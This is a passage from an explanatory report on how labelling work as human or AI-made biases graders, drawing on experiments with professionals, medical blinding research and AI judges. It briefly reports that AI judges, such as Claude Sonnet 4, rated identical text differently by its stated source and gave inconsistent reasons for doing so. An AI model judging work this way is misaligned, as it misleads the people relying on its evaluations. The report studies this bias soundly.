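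Participants in both experiments were members of the public with no evident stake in the outcome, so the results are a baseline. Detecting a 7.5-point difference between the swings of threatened and unthreatened graders, such as practicing and retired lawyers, takes about 1,400 independent judgements from each group under each labeling. The total of 5,600 is four times as many as the comparison between blind and open-label grading needs. If a study of 40 lawyers finds no difference between the groups, that is very weak evidence that there is none.

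Swapping labels also deceives graders. Experimenters should tell them the truth afterwards, as Nahar and colleagues did, and keep the resulting grades out of training data and release decisions.

### AI judges

Replacing human graders with AI models may not avoid this bias, even though the models have no livelihood to lose. Haverals and Martin gave the same pairs to 13 models. The models chose the AI's version 49.4% of the time when blind, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a swing of 34.3 points between true and swapped labels. Every model was more biased than the human participants. The models may have learned the bias from human writing and human feedback.

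The models' written reasons also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in the science fiction version when the text was attributed to Queneau, but dismissed the same words as excessive when it was attributed to AI.

AI judges don't always behave this way. Nahar and colleagues gave their comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models' ratings hardly changed. Those models were mostly newer, and they were judging logic, which is less a matter of taste than style, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Hiding the source from an AI judge takes little effort, and it is sensible to do so until someone has tested that judge on the task at hand.

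### How graders see through blinding

Graders may still think about the source after the label is removed. AI systems have habits of phrasing and layout that graders learn to spot by handling their output every day. Length can also reveal the source. Haverals and Martin's human and AI texts were about equally long on average, but in the style called "Feminine", Queneau's version had 432 words and GPT-4's had 135. GPT-4 also used a more varied vocabulary in 26 of the 30 pairs.

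Some errors also reveal who wrote a text. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter *e*, and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Anyone who knew that language models of that period had trouble with individual letters could have guessed that a model wrote it. An experimenter can't remove a clue like this, because it is also a real fault for which the text deserves to lose marks.

Guessing accuracy varies widely. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people generally can't tell AI content from human content reliably better than chance. In seven studies of application statements and academic texts, the average accuracy, weighted by sample size, was 58%. Results for professionals and other experienced judges vary much more.

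| Graders | Material | Number | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| University instructors of English | Translations into Arabic | 20 | 28% of machine translations |
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Research manuscripts | 20 | 54% |
| Medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 17 | 56% |
| Security professionals | Phishing-related content | 21 | 57% |
| University lecturers | Academic texts | 63 | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human texts |
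| Physical therapy admissions raters | Personal statements | 2 | 97% and 99% of AI statements |

The general conclusion is a little too reassuring for someone planning a blind evaluation. Many of these studies had too few graders to detect better-than-chance performance. Two raters were also almost never wrong, which an average doesn't show, and a professional panel may consist of people like them. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI-written research proposals and 72% of the human ones. Two leading AI models did the same task almost perfectly, so AI judges may be harder to blind than people.

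Suspecting AI also helps graders detect it. In one small study in Ramos's review, 21 women conversed by text with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. Their accuracy in telling which was 52% when they didn't know that AI might be involved and 85% when they did. Paid graders nearly always know that AI might be involved. A company can make them less certain by mixing human work into what they grade, but they will still look for signs of AI.

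The format of the work can matter as much as its content. *SLIDEFORGE* (2026) describes a test in which people classified presentation slides as human-made or AI-generated. They judged slides by Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, to be AI-generated 77.4% of the time, compared with 23.6% for the human originals and 10.7% for slides by SlideForge, an agent built to make slides. A prejudice against AI would therefore have counted against the human designers more often than against SlideForge.

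### The guess test and the blinding index

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking each grader whether a person or an AI made the work, with "don't know" as an option. The question should come after the grade, because asking it first encourages graders to think about the source while they judge.

Medical researchers summarise such answers with the Bang blinding index, which the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. For AI work, it is:

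*index = share of graders who guess AI − share who guess human*

Graders who answer "don't know" count in the total but not as right or wrong guesses. The calculation for human work is the same, except that "human" is the correct guess. An index of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, −1 that everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 that right and wrong guesses balanced. By convention, an index between −0.2 and 0.2 counts as good blinding.

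He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) used the index in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, which covered 3,495 heart scans. Either an AI system or a sonographer (a scan technician) first measured how well the heart was pumping. A cardiologist then corrected the measurement and guessed its source. The cardiologists were right 32.3% of the time, wrong 24.2% of the time and unsure the rest of the time. The counts give an index of 0.075 for the AI's measurements and 0.088 for the sonographers' (the published text swaps these two figures). In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed readings by AI or by junior colleagues and guessed the source no better than chance, with indices of 0.007 and −0.031.

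Some bias can remain even when the blinding passes the test. Suppose graders take 2 points out of 10 off any article they think AI wrote, and 58% of them guess the source correctly, whether it is the AI or a reporter. Then 58% of those who read the AI's article think AI wrote it, so it loses 1.16 points on average. Of those who read the reporter's article, 42% wrongly think AI wrote it, so it loses 0.84 points. The AI's article therefore loses 0.32 points more than the reporter's, which is 0.16 times the full penalty. The Bang index is also 0.16, which counts as good blinding.

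More generally, the bias that remains in a blind comparison is:

*remaining bias = penalty × (share who guess AI for AI work − share who guess AI for human work)*

For the four physics reviewers, the second term is 0.79 − 0.28, or 0.51, so blinding would have removed only about half of any penalty. For Claude Code's slides, it is 0.774 − 0.236, or about 0.54. These figures probably overstate the share of the penalty that remains after blinding, because a grader who only suspects AI may mark the work down less than one who has read a label. But if the people most worried about AI are also the best at spotting it, more of the penalty will remain than the average guess rate implies.

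The expression in brackets is the newest of three measures compared in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025). One of the paper's examples, an acupuncture trial, shows why it is useful. All 42 patients who had the real treatment guessed that they had, which gives a Bang index of 1 and on its own would suggest that blinding had failed completely. But 19 of the 21 patients who had the sham treatment also thought it was real. Belief differed little between the groups, so it could hardly have biased the comparison.

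The same could happen with graders who assume that AI wrote everything. The comparison would be fair, but all the scores would be too low, which matters if the evaluation has a pass mark.

Another difficulty with the guess test is that a guess can follow from the grade. An editor who thinks AI writes badly will mark a weak article down for its weakness and then guess that AI wrote it. Cardiologists reading the heart scans may likewise have guessed more readily when they found something wrong. They had changed the AI's measurements by about 3.5 percentage points on average when they guessed the source, and by 1.85 when they were unsure. One remedy is to have a separate group of similar people guess the source without grading anything, which shows how recognisable the work is but not what the graders themselves believed.

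### What medical trials show about blinding

Medicine has much more experience with blinding than AI evaluation does, and its evidence on whether blinding matters is divided. An assessor judging whether a wound has healed, for example, may know which treatment the patient received. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) found 21 trials in which two assessors judged the same outcome but only one knew the treatment. Assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect on the odds of failure by an average of 36%, with a plausible range from 4% to 57%. If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of failure to 50% of those in the comparison group, unblinded assessors would typically have put the figure at 32%.

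A few judgements produced this large effect. Blind and open-label assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the typical trial, and changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. So even when blind and open-label graders mostly agree, an AI system's overall result may still be biased.

Eight years later, the MetaBLIND study seemed to contradict this. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 142 meta-analyses that covered 1,153 trials. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the ratio between the two sets of results was 1.01, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.18. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation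 of medication-related harms*, which covers drug side effects in 858 trials, gives a ratio of 1.00 for assessors.

Hróbjartsson's team compared two assessments of the same patients, while MetaBLIND compared different trials. Trials that blind their assessors may also be larger and better run, which can hide or mimic the effect of blinding. For this reason, Hróbjartsson argued in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* that comparisons within a trial are more reliable.

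Later reviews support that view but suggest a smaller bias than the first estimate. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined comparisons within and between trials. Those within trials gave a ratio of 0.86, with a range from 0.81 to 0.92. Those between trials gave 0.82 before adjusting for other differences and 1.04 in the one study that adjusted for them. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors also exaggerated benefits by 0.23 standard deviations when they scored patients on a scale.

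On balance, knowing the treatment seems to bias subjective judgements, by an amount that varies from trial to trial. An average bias near zero across many trials wouldn't show that any particular trial was unbiased. This matters more for AI, where graders have opposing interests. If threatened graders mark a system down and invested graders mark it up, a review of many evaluations could find no average effect of blinding even though every evaluation was biased.

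Comparing published blind and open-label evaluations of AI would have MetaBLIND's weakness, because the systems, tasks and graders would all differ. Randomising labels within one evaluation avoids this problem. Moustgaard and colleagues advised researchers to keep blinding until someone had repeated MetaBLIND.

The medical evidence gives little support to the idea that a personal stake makes the bias worse. Hróbjartsson and colleagues rated how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of how much the assessor wanted the treatment to work, and found no clear link with bias. With only 21 trials, they could have missed a link. Being involved in a trial is also a much weaker stake than having a career under threat.

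### What blinding costs

Disguising the source more thoroughly also hides more of the actual work from the graders. Suppose the publisher rewrites every article to have the same length, layout and plain phrasing. Editors will find it harder to tell who wrote what, but if the reporter's articles were more concise than the AI's, the rewriting has removed a real advantage. If an AI system does the rewriting, it may also add its own habits to the reporter's prose.

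Blinding limited what the trial on heart scans could test. Guidelines recommend measuring over several heartbeats, which busy staff rarely do. The AI could measure every one, but He and colleagues showed cardiologists its tracing of only one heartbeat, because a complete set would have revealed that the AI made it. The trial was a fair test of the AI on one heartbeat, but it didn't test the AI's ability to measure several.

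*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) has a similar problem. Clinicians compared answers from different AI tools without knowing which company had made each one. The researchers treated comparisons that included citations as secondary, because the choice and style of citations can reveal the tool. Yet two of the five questions were about the quality of an answer's sources and how easy the answer was to check, and a clinician would judge both mostly by the citations.

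An evaluator can reduce this loss by grading twice. One group of graders sees a standardised version and judges whether the content is correct, and another sees the original and judges how well it serves the reader. If the AI does much worse on the original, the reason could be its presentation or the graders' prejudice against it. Swapping the labels on the originals would help to show which.

Some work can't be disguised. A tutor who answers instantly at any hour is obviously a machine, and so is a programmer who rewrites thousands of files overnight. AI-generated video and music can carry watermarks that are hard to remove. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which uses AI models to judge creative work, had this problem and stopped models from rating anything made by their own model family.

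Even then, an evaluator can often hide which company built the system. That protects against an employee's loyalty to their own company's model, but not against a professional's dislike of being replaced by any machine.

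## What professionals did when told a machine had done the work

Members of the public tend to favor work they believe a person made, even when nobody's job depends on their answer. If a threat to someone's livelihood adds to that bias, professionals should show a stronger bias when they judge work from their own field. Researchers have tested this with radiologists, journalists, programmers, teachers and translators, mostly by keeping the work the same and changing its stated source.

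### Radiologists

For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and advice that gave findings and a diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, and in two of the eight cases it was deliberately wrong. Some participants read that the advice came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist, and the rest that it came from CHEST-AI, an AI model. Both were described as having a record on a par with experts.

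On a seven-point scale, the radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher when it was labeled as coming from a human, with a standard error of 0.15. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and an effect usually counts as significant if it is at least twice its standard error.) The other physicians rated it 0.22 points higher, with a standard error of 0.16, so that difference is not significant.

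It is tempting to conclude that the label matters only to the specialists whom the machine imitates. But one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two groups differ. That requires comparing the effects directly:

*difference = 0.53 − 0.22 = 0.31*

*standard error of the difference = √(0.15² + 0.16²) = 0.22*

The difference is 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.74, where −0.12 would mean the other physicians were slightly more biased.

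The radiologists don't clearly differ from the public either. Their penalty works out to roughly 0.4 standard deviations. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the public's penalty for the reliability of AI-labeled advice was 0.28, which is within the margin of error for the radiologists' figure.

The rating also covered more than the advice, since two of the four questions it averaged were about how much the physician trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. A radiologist might prefer to consult Dr. Johnson because a colleague can talk through a difficult case, and that preference would lower CHEST-AI's score even if the radiologist thought its advice was just as good.

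The team repeated the experiment two years later with the same X-rays, and the aversion did not reappear. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found that 106 radiologists rated the advice 0.02 points higher when it was labeled as AI, while 117 other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their own diagnoses when the advice had the AI label.

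The researchers first suspected that the new participants knew more about AI or liked it better, but the data didn't support this. Their other explanation was that the first experiment had included wrong advice and the second had not. To check, they compared ratings of correct advice that came without marks on the X-ray, the only condition the two experiments shared. The average rating for advice labeled as AI was 4.96 in the first experiment and 5.28 in the second, while the average for advice labeled as human barely changed, from 5.28 to 5.26. Physicians who had also received wrong advice from the supposed AI apparently trusted it less even when it was right, but the same errors didn't reduce their trust in Dr. Johnson. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same reaction to machine errors in people forecasting students' grades.

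That account is plausible, but nobody assigned physicians at random to see errors or not, and two years had passed. The first experiment's public data may allow a more direct check. The cases appeared in random order, so if the files record that order, anyone can see whether radiologists rated CHEST-AI lower after they first saw it make a mistake.

### Journalists

Two experiments on journalists gave conflicting results. Van der Kaa and Krahmer (2014), in *Robot Reporters or Human Journalists*, showed 232 Dutch speakers, 64 of them journalists, a report on a football match or on stock prices. Software had written both reports, but the byline named either a computer or a journalist. The journalists trusted the human byline more than the computer one, while ordinary readers trusted both equally.

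In a South Korean study, *Intrusion of software robots into journalism*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2017) took articles by an algorithm and by a journalist and gave each either its true byline or the other's. Both the public and journalists scored articles higher when the byline named the algorithm, even though the journalists were then favoring work they believed a competitor had done.

The two teams asked different questions, which may partly explain the disagreement. The Korean participants judged the quality of the articles, while the Dutch participants judged the trustworthiness and expertise of both the writer and the text. The Dutch journalists gave the computer more credit for expertise than ordinary readers did, and several said something like "This is actually not bad for a computer." A journalist can think that software writes a competent match report and still trust a colleague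 more, because the colleague can call the club to check a name.

Reactions may also depend on country. *AI voices reduce cognitive activity?* describes a comparison in which American readers thought AI-generated news was worse than human news and Chinese readers thought it was better. Attitudes also vary within a country. *Newspaper journalists' attitudes towards robot journalism* (2018) sorted 47 South Korean newspaper journalists into three types: some thought journalism was beyond a robot's abilities, some feared the consequences, and some were fairly optimistic. The average for such a group depends on how many of each type take part.

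The Dutch result also comes from a small sample. If the journalists were split evenly between the bylines, about 32 saw each one, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. Small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect, so the true preference for a human byline is probably weaker than measured.

### Programmers

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment, from before programmers had today's language models, in which software engineers reviewed code changes inside a brain scanner. The engineers rejected changes more often when they were labeled as machine-written. They also admitted to a bias against machines about three times as large as their gender bias. According to *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025),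 they justified this bias by calling the code "too complex and less understandable", although people had written it.

In a larger experiment by Gai, Hou and Tu, 1,026 engineers at a Chinese technology company reviewed a piece of Python code. Some read that its author had used AI. Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) reports that this lowered ratings of the author's competence from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. But ratings of the code itself differed by only 0.12 points, which could be chance.

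An engineer who had help has given less proof of their own skill, so a grader may reasonably think less of the engineer without thinking less of the code. Only a lower mark for the code would be source bias, and this experiment found little sign of that.

The competence penalty came almost entirely from engineers who had not adopted AI tools. They took off 0.90 points, according to Dataconomy. Their penalty was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 for adopters.

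Butler and colleagues then ran an experiment at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code at least occasionally. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four code changes, each with a note stating either that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI had been used. Whether the note disclosed AI use made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author. The estimated penalty in competence ratings was 0.03 standard deviations and plausibly no more than 0.13, which rules out an average penalty as large as the one in China.

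The AI label didn't seem to bias these engineers, but the author's stated rank did. They rated identical code 0.15 standard deviations higher when it was attributed to a principal engineer instead of a beginner, and they rated the author's competence 0.18 higher.

The AI label was easier to overlook than the author's rank, which is one reason for caution. The rank stayed at the top of the screen beside a name and a picture, while the label was one sentence in a longer note. Some reviewers certainly read it, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labeled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the other code. But reviewers who missed the label couldn't have reacted to it, and Butler and colleagues didn't test how many missed it.

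The participants' employer may have affected the results too. Microsoft sells an AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, so its engineers had a stake in AI's success as well as a reason to feel threatened by it, and they knew Microsoft was running the study. Loyalty or financial interest could have offset some resentment of AI. The label also described AI as an assistant to a named colleague, who stayed responsible for the code. Engineers might react differently to a system that does the whole job.

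### What they did with the work

Some experiments also recorded decisions, which often didn't match the ratings. The radiologists in the first X-ray experiment rated advice from CHEST-AI lower than Dr. Johnson's but seem to have followed it about as readily. Their diagnoses were about 40% more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the label made no significant difference, although the margin of error was wide enough to allow a moderate one. Twenty-eight percent of them gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

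Gaube and colleagues suggested that the gap in ratings might have been too small to change a diagnosis, or that the ratings didn't reflect what physicians really thought. Some may have felt a good radiologist should express doubts about a machine. If so, grades collected on a form would exaggerate how much professionals distrust AI in practice.

In Greece, teachers' ratings and decisions went in opposite directions. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. A list beside the mark showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The list implied a mark of 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the 5 was always wrong. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others read that an algorithm had. They then entered their own mark.

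When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks missed the correct one by an average of 1.39 points if they were told a colleague had given the 5, and by 1.59 if they were told the algorithm had. They corrected less of the error when they were told it was the algorithm's. When the 5 was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. The published figure for the harsh case is a 22% larger error, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, but the plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Statistical adjustment shouldn't usually change the result of a large randomised experiment that much, so the smaller figure is a safer guide to the size of the effect.

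Yet the same teachers rated the algorithm as less able, fair and responsible than a colleague. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." The team attributes this to teachers taking strictness as a sign of competence in a machine. But the teachers answered the questions about competence after entering their marks, so some may have been justifying a mark they had already decided not to change.

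Teachers also judge feedback by who they think wrote it. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that randomly labelled feedback written by AI. Teachers found the feedback less credible, useful and fair when it was labelled as AI-written, and 73% preferred the version attributed to a teacher.

In one experiment, 273 trainee teachers in Germany received feedback on a lesson goal from an expert, a fellow student or a language model, without being told which. The trainees guessed the source, rated the feedback and then rewrote the goal. They rated the model's feedback more highly when they thought a person had written it. But how much of the feedback they used was clearly linked only to its quality, as judged by the researchers, and not to their guess about the source. The ratings are weaker evidence than ratings from studies that label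 the source at random, because the trainees may have based their guesses on their opinions of the feedback.

The main evidence on translators comes from how they correct texts. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student*, summarise a 2020 experiment by Daems and Macken on working professionals. Some believed they were revising a human translation and others believed they were correcting a machine translation, and some of them were wrong. They made the most changes to machine translations they thought were human, and those changes also improved the text most.

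The translators made fewer corrections to the machine's translation when it was labelled as machine work than when it was labelled as human work, although a prejudice against machines would predict more. They may have held a human colleague to a higher standard, or treated correcting a machine as a job to do quickly. Either way, a developer who measured quality by the number of corrections would have thought the translation better when it was labelled as machine work. Scores and corrections from the same profession can therefore be biased in opposite directions.

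Li and Daems's study is too small to settle which explanation is right. Sixteen Chinese translation students each revised one human and one machine translation, after guessing which was which. The researchers scored each revision by the share of errors fixed, minus any new errors, with serious errors counting double. On the machine's news translation, the seven students who recognised the source averaged 0.20, and the one who thought it human scored 0.29. On the human news translation, the four students who thought it was a machine's averaged 0.04, and the other four averaged 0.20. Better translators may be better at both revising and guessing, which could explain that gap.

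### Self-interest, expertise, familiarity or chance

None of these experiments randomly made some professionals feel more threatened than others. The painting experiment by Zhang and colleagues did randomise a threat, but not to the participants' own jobs. The evidence on professionals is therefore indirect.

If self-interest were the main cause, people in the occupation the AI imitates should react worse to an AI label than outsiders do. The results for Dutch journalists fit that prediction, those for Korean journalists contradict it, and the comparison of radiologists with other physicians is inconclusive. Professionals who deliberately marked AI down to protect their jobs would also have reason to overrule it, but the Greek teachers overruled AI less often than they overruled a colleague. That is evidence against deliberate marking down, but weaker evidence against resentment, which could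 lower a score without changing a decision.

In one of the X-ray studies, Gaube and colleagues asked physicians whether they agreed that "AI poses a threat to my career". However, they averaged the answer with answers to two questions about AI's effects on society, and used the average to adjust for general differences between physicians. To test for self-interest, they would have needed to check whether the label lowered ratings more among physicians who felt threatened. Even then, fear of AI and a low opinion of it might share a cause, such as a bad experience with earlier software.

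Expertise explains some of the radiology results without self-interest. Wrong advice lowered the radiologists' ratings by 1.00 point and the other physicians' by only 0.40, so the radiologists were much better at noticing it. If people forgive machines less readily than colleagues, those who notice more errors will mark machines down more. But expertise alone doesn't produce low marks. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians who didn't know the sources rated an AI's advice at least as highly as an expert's.

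Familiarity with AI fits the programming results best. The penalty appeared among engineers who didn't use AI but not among those who did, and it didn't appear at a company where nearly everyone used it. But engineers choose whether to use AI, and those who feel most threatened by it may avoid it, in which case users and non-users also differ in how threatened they feel. General attitudes toward AI can have similar effects on people with no stake in it. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that readers of short fiction who liked AI were more willing to recommend stories with an AI label. Giving AI tools to a random half of a group of non-users and testing everyone some months later would separate the effect of familiarity from the traits of people who choose to use AI.

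According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the Greek teachers who deferred most to the algorithm's harsh marks were younger, had postgraduate degrees and felt confident with technology. Choosing graders who are used to AI may reduce prejudice against it but let more of its mistakes through.

Chance could account for several of the remaining differences. Detecting a gap of 0.31 points between radiologists and other physicians, with the usual 80% probability, would take about 1,000 participants, roughly four times as many as the first X-ray experiment had. A review of the field would also miss any unpublished study that found no effect.

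On balance, seeing a machine's errors and being unfamiliar with AI explain these results better than a threatened livelihood does. A threat could still have a substantial effect, since the radiology comparison doesn't rule out one as large as three-quarters of a point, but nobody has shown any effect among working professionals. An evaluator therefore has no good basis for adding a fixed number of points to every grade from a threatened profession.

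Most of this evidence is also old. The experiments on journalists, the first one on radiologists, the brain-scanner study and the one on working translators all predate ChatGPT. In 2014, a "computer" that wrote football reports just filled in templates, so few journalists can have expected it to take over most of their work. Professionals in 2026 have more reason to feel threatened, which should strengthen any bias from self-interest, but they are far more used to AI, which seems to weaken it. The Microsoft experiment comes closest to present conditions, and its participants worked for a company that profits from AI.

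## Telling bias from high standards in blind grading

Experts sometimes mark AI work down even when nobody has told them that a machine made it. They may be seeing faults that others miss, but an expert who reads AI text every week may also recognise it without a label and penalise it for its source. A developer who dismisses all such marks as prejudice will leave real faults in the model, but treating them all as fair may train the model to make its work look human.

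### Trained writers as judges

The most detailed evidence comes from creative writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading US master's programs. For each of 50 well-known authors, such as Alice Munro and Haruki Murakami, three of the writers each wrote a 200-to-450-word passage in the author's style. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of the content to cover. They had no time limit and earned $75 a passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, got the same instructions.

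The same 28 writers then judged unlabeled pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by AI, and none of them saw their own work. A group of 131 college-educated members of the public also judged the pairs. Three writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority in each group determined that group's verdict.

For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete books of each of 30 living authors. They left out the passage that the writers had imitated. The table shows how often the majority preferred the AI's passage.

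| Judges | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers | Which is better written? | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Lay readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 47.3% | 80.0% |

In the first round, the writers thought the human passage was better written in 82.7% of pairs, while lay readers slightly preferred the AI passage. Severity can't explain this, because a severe judge is equally hard on both passages in a pair. The writers had a reason to favor the human passages, since people like themselves had written them. But the researchers had trouble recruiting because many writers wouldn't work with people who study AI, so those who agreed were probably less hostile to AI than their profession as a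 whole.

A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), covers the same 28 writers and a larger group of 516 lay readers. It analyzes 10,920 individual judgements instead of majority votes. An odds ratio above 1 means a preference for the AI. For writing quality, the writers' odds ratio was 0.13 in the first round and 1.87 after fine-tuning, while the lay readers' was 1.82 and then 5.42.

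These ratios are easy to misread. An odds ratio of 0.13 seems to mean that the writers chose the human passage nearly eight times as often as the AI's. But the paper's own estimates of how often readers chose the AI show that the ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. In a forced choice, each of these is the inverse of the other. If *p* is the share of choices that went to the AI:

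*odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ p] = [p ÷ (1 − p)]²*

By back-calculation, the writers chose the AI passages about 27% of the time in the first round and 58% after fine-tuning. Lay readers chose them 57% and then 70% of the time. In the first round, the writers therefore preferred the human passages by a little under three to one, which is still a strong preference. Their later preference for the AI was mild, with a plausible range of 52% to 63%. It was also based on only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones, so a few very good passages could have had a large effect.

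The writers agreed with one another far more than lay readers did. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 for writing quality in the first round and 0.67 in the second. For the 516 lay readers, it was 0.08 and 0.12. Lay readers mostly praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow, and one complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. That reader marked the passage down for doing what the task required, not out of bias.

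### Faults or telltale signs

One explanation of the reversal is that the AI's writing improved and the writers noticed. The writers had preferred GPT-4o's text in only 12% of its pairs before fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe that kind of AI writing as full of clichés, ornate language and needless explanation. The writers also gave specific reasons. Two who judged the same imitations of Annie Ernaux separately criticised the same passage for explaining too much.

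The other explanation is that the writers recognised the AI in the first round and could no longer do so in the second. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the AI passages written from instructions alone, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Writers with a prejudice against AI could have acted on it in the first round, but it would have had no effect on the results in the second, even if every writer still held it.

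Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to connect writers' preferences with how detectable the AI text was. In the first round, each one-unit rise in a passage's detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, cut the odds that a writer would choose it by a factor of about 7.5. But nearly every human passage scored close to 0 and nearly every AI passage close to 1, so a one-unit rise is almost the same as replacing a human passage with an AI one. The writers' odds ratio of 0.13 already implies a factor of about 7.7 (1 ÷ 0.13). The detection result therefore mostly restates the writers' preference and can't show what caused it.

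The researchers estimated that clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and the writers' choices in the first round. Three features of style together accounted for about 25%. The rest could come from unmeasured faults or from writers recognising the AI. Even the part due to clichés is ambiguous, because a cliché is both a fault in the writing and a clue to its source. Software also detects AI differently from a reader, so the writers may have spotted fewer of the AI passages than Pangram did.

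The agreement figures give some support to the first explanation. The writers agreed more when the AI became hard to spot, but their agreement should have fallen if it had come mainly from all of them spotting the AI and rejecting it. They evidently shared a standard that didn't depend on knowing the source, although the reuse of 30 AI passages could have raised the second figure somewhat.

Earlier experiments also suggest how much of the writers' preference could come from recognising AI text. The AI got 27% of the writers' choices, which is −1.02 in log-odds. Believing that AI wrote a text lowered its log-odds by 0.28 in the experiment by Haverals and Martin and by 0.69 in the one by Zhu and colleagues. If every writer recognised every AI passage and applied the larger penalty, the AI would have got about 42% of their choices without it, and they would still have preferred the human passages.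 Professionals may penalise AI more heavily than the public does, but their penalty would have to be about one and a half times the larger one to explain the whole preference. High standards therefore probably account for a good part of the 82.7%, and recognition may account for some of the rest.

### What the writers said afterwards

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers for about an hour each. Each first received 15 pairs of passages and learned which ones AI had written. In ten of the pairs, another judge had preferred the AI's passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred the AI's passage to a colleague's.

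Some writers questioned the criteria they had used. One thought they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and might have passed over something more original. Others now valued writing for the process and human experience behind it, which no judge can see on the page. Another said "you want to always be picking the person" and was more disappointed that they had picked AI themselves than that other people had.

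The interviews show that some writers had a motive for bias, because they wanted the human to win, at least after they learned the result. They also suggest that learning the source can change a grader's standards. A writer who used to judge the words on the page but now cares about how they were produced might grade the same passage differently next time.

The writers' explanations can't show that the motive affected their blind choices. The agents in the experiment by Moore and colleagues believed their own biased valuations, so a writer could describe their reasons honestly and still be wrong about them. The AI had also won all 15 pairs sent to each writer, so the writers weren't asked to think about the pairs it lost, where a penalty for recognised AI would have operated.

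Changing one's criteria isn't necessarily a sign of bias either. The writer who regretted choosing the more readable passage may have been right that readability is a poor test of literary fiction. To check whether new criteria are sincere, a researcher could ask the writers to apply them to fresh, unlabeled pairs, some with two human passages and others with one human and one AI passage. Writers who sincerely hold a new standard would apply it to the all-human pairs too. If they cite originality only when one of the passages looks like AI, they are probably using it as an excuse.

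### Contracts professors

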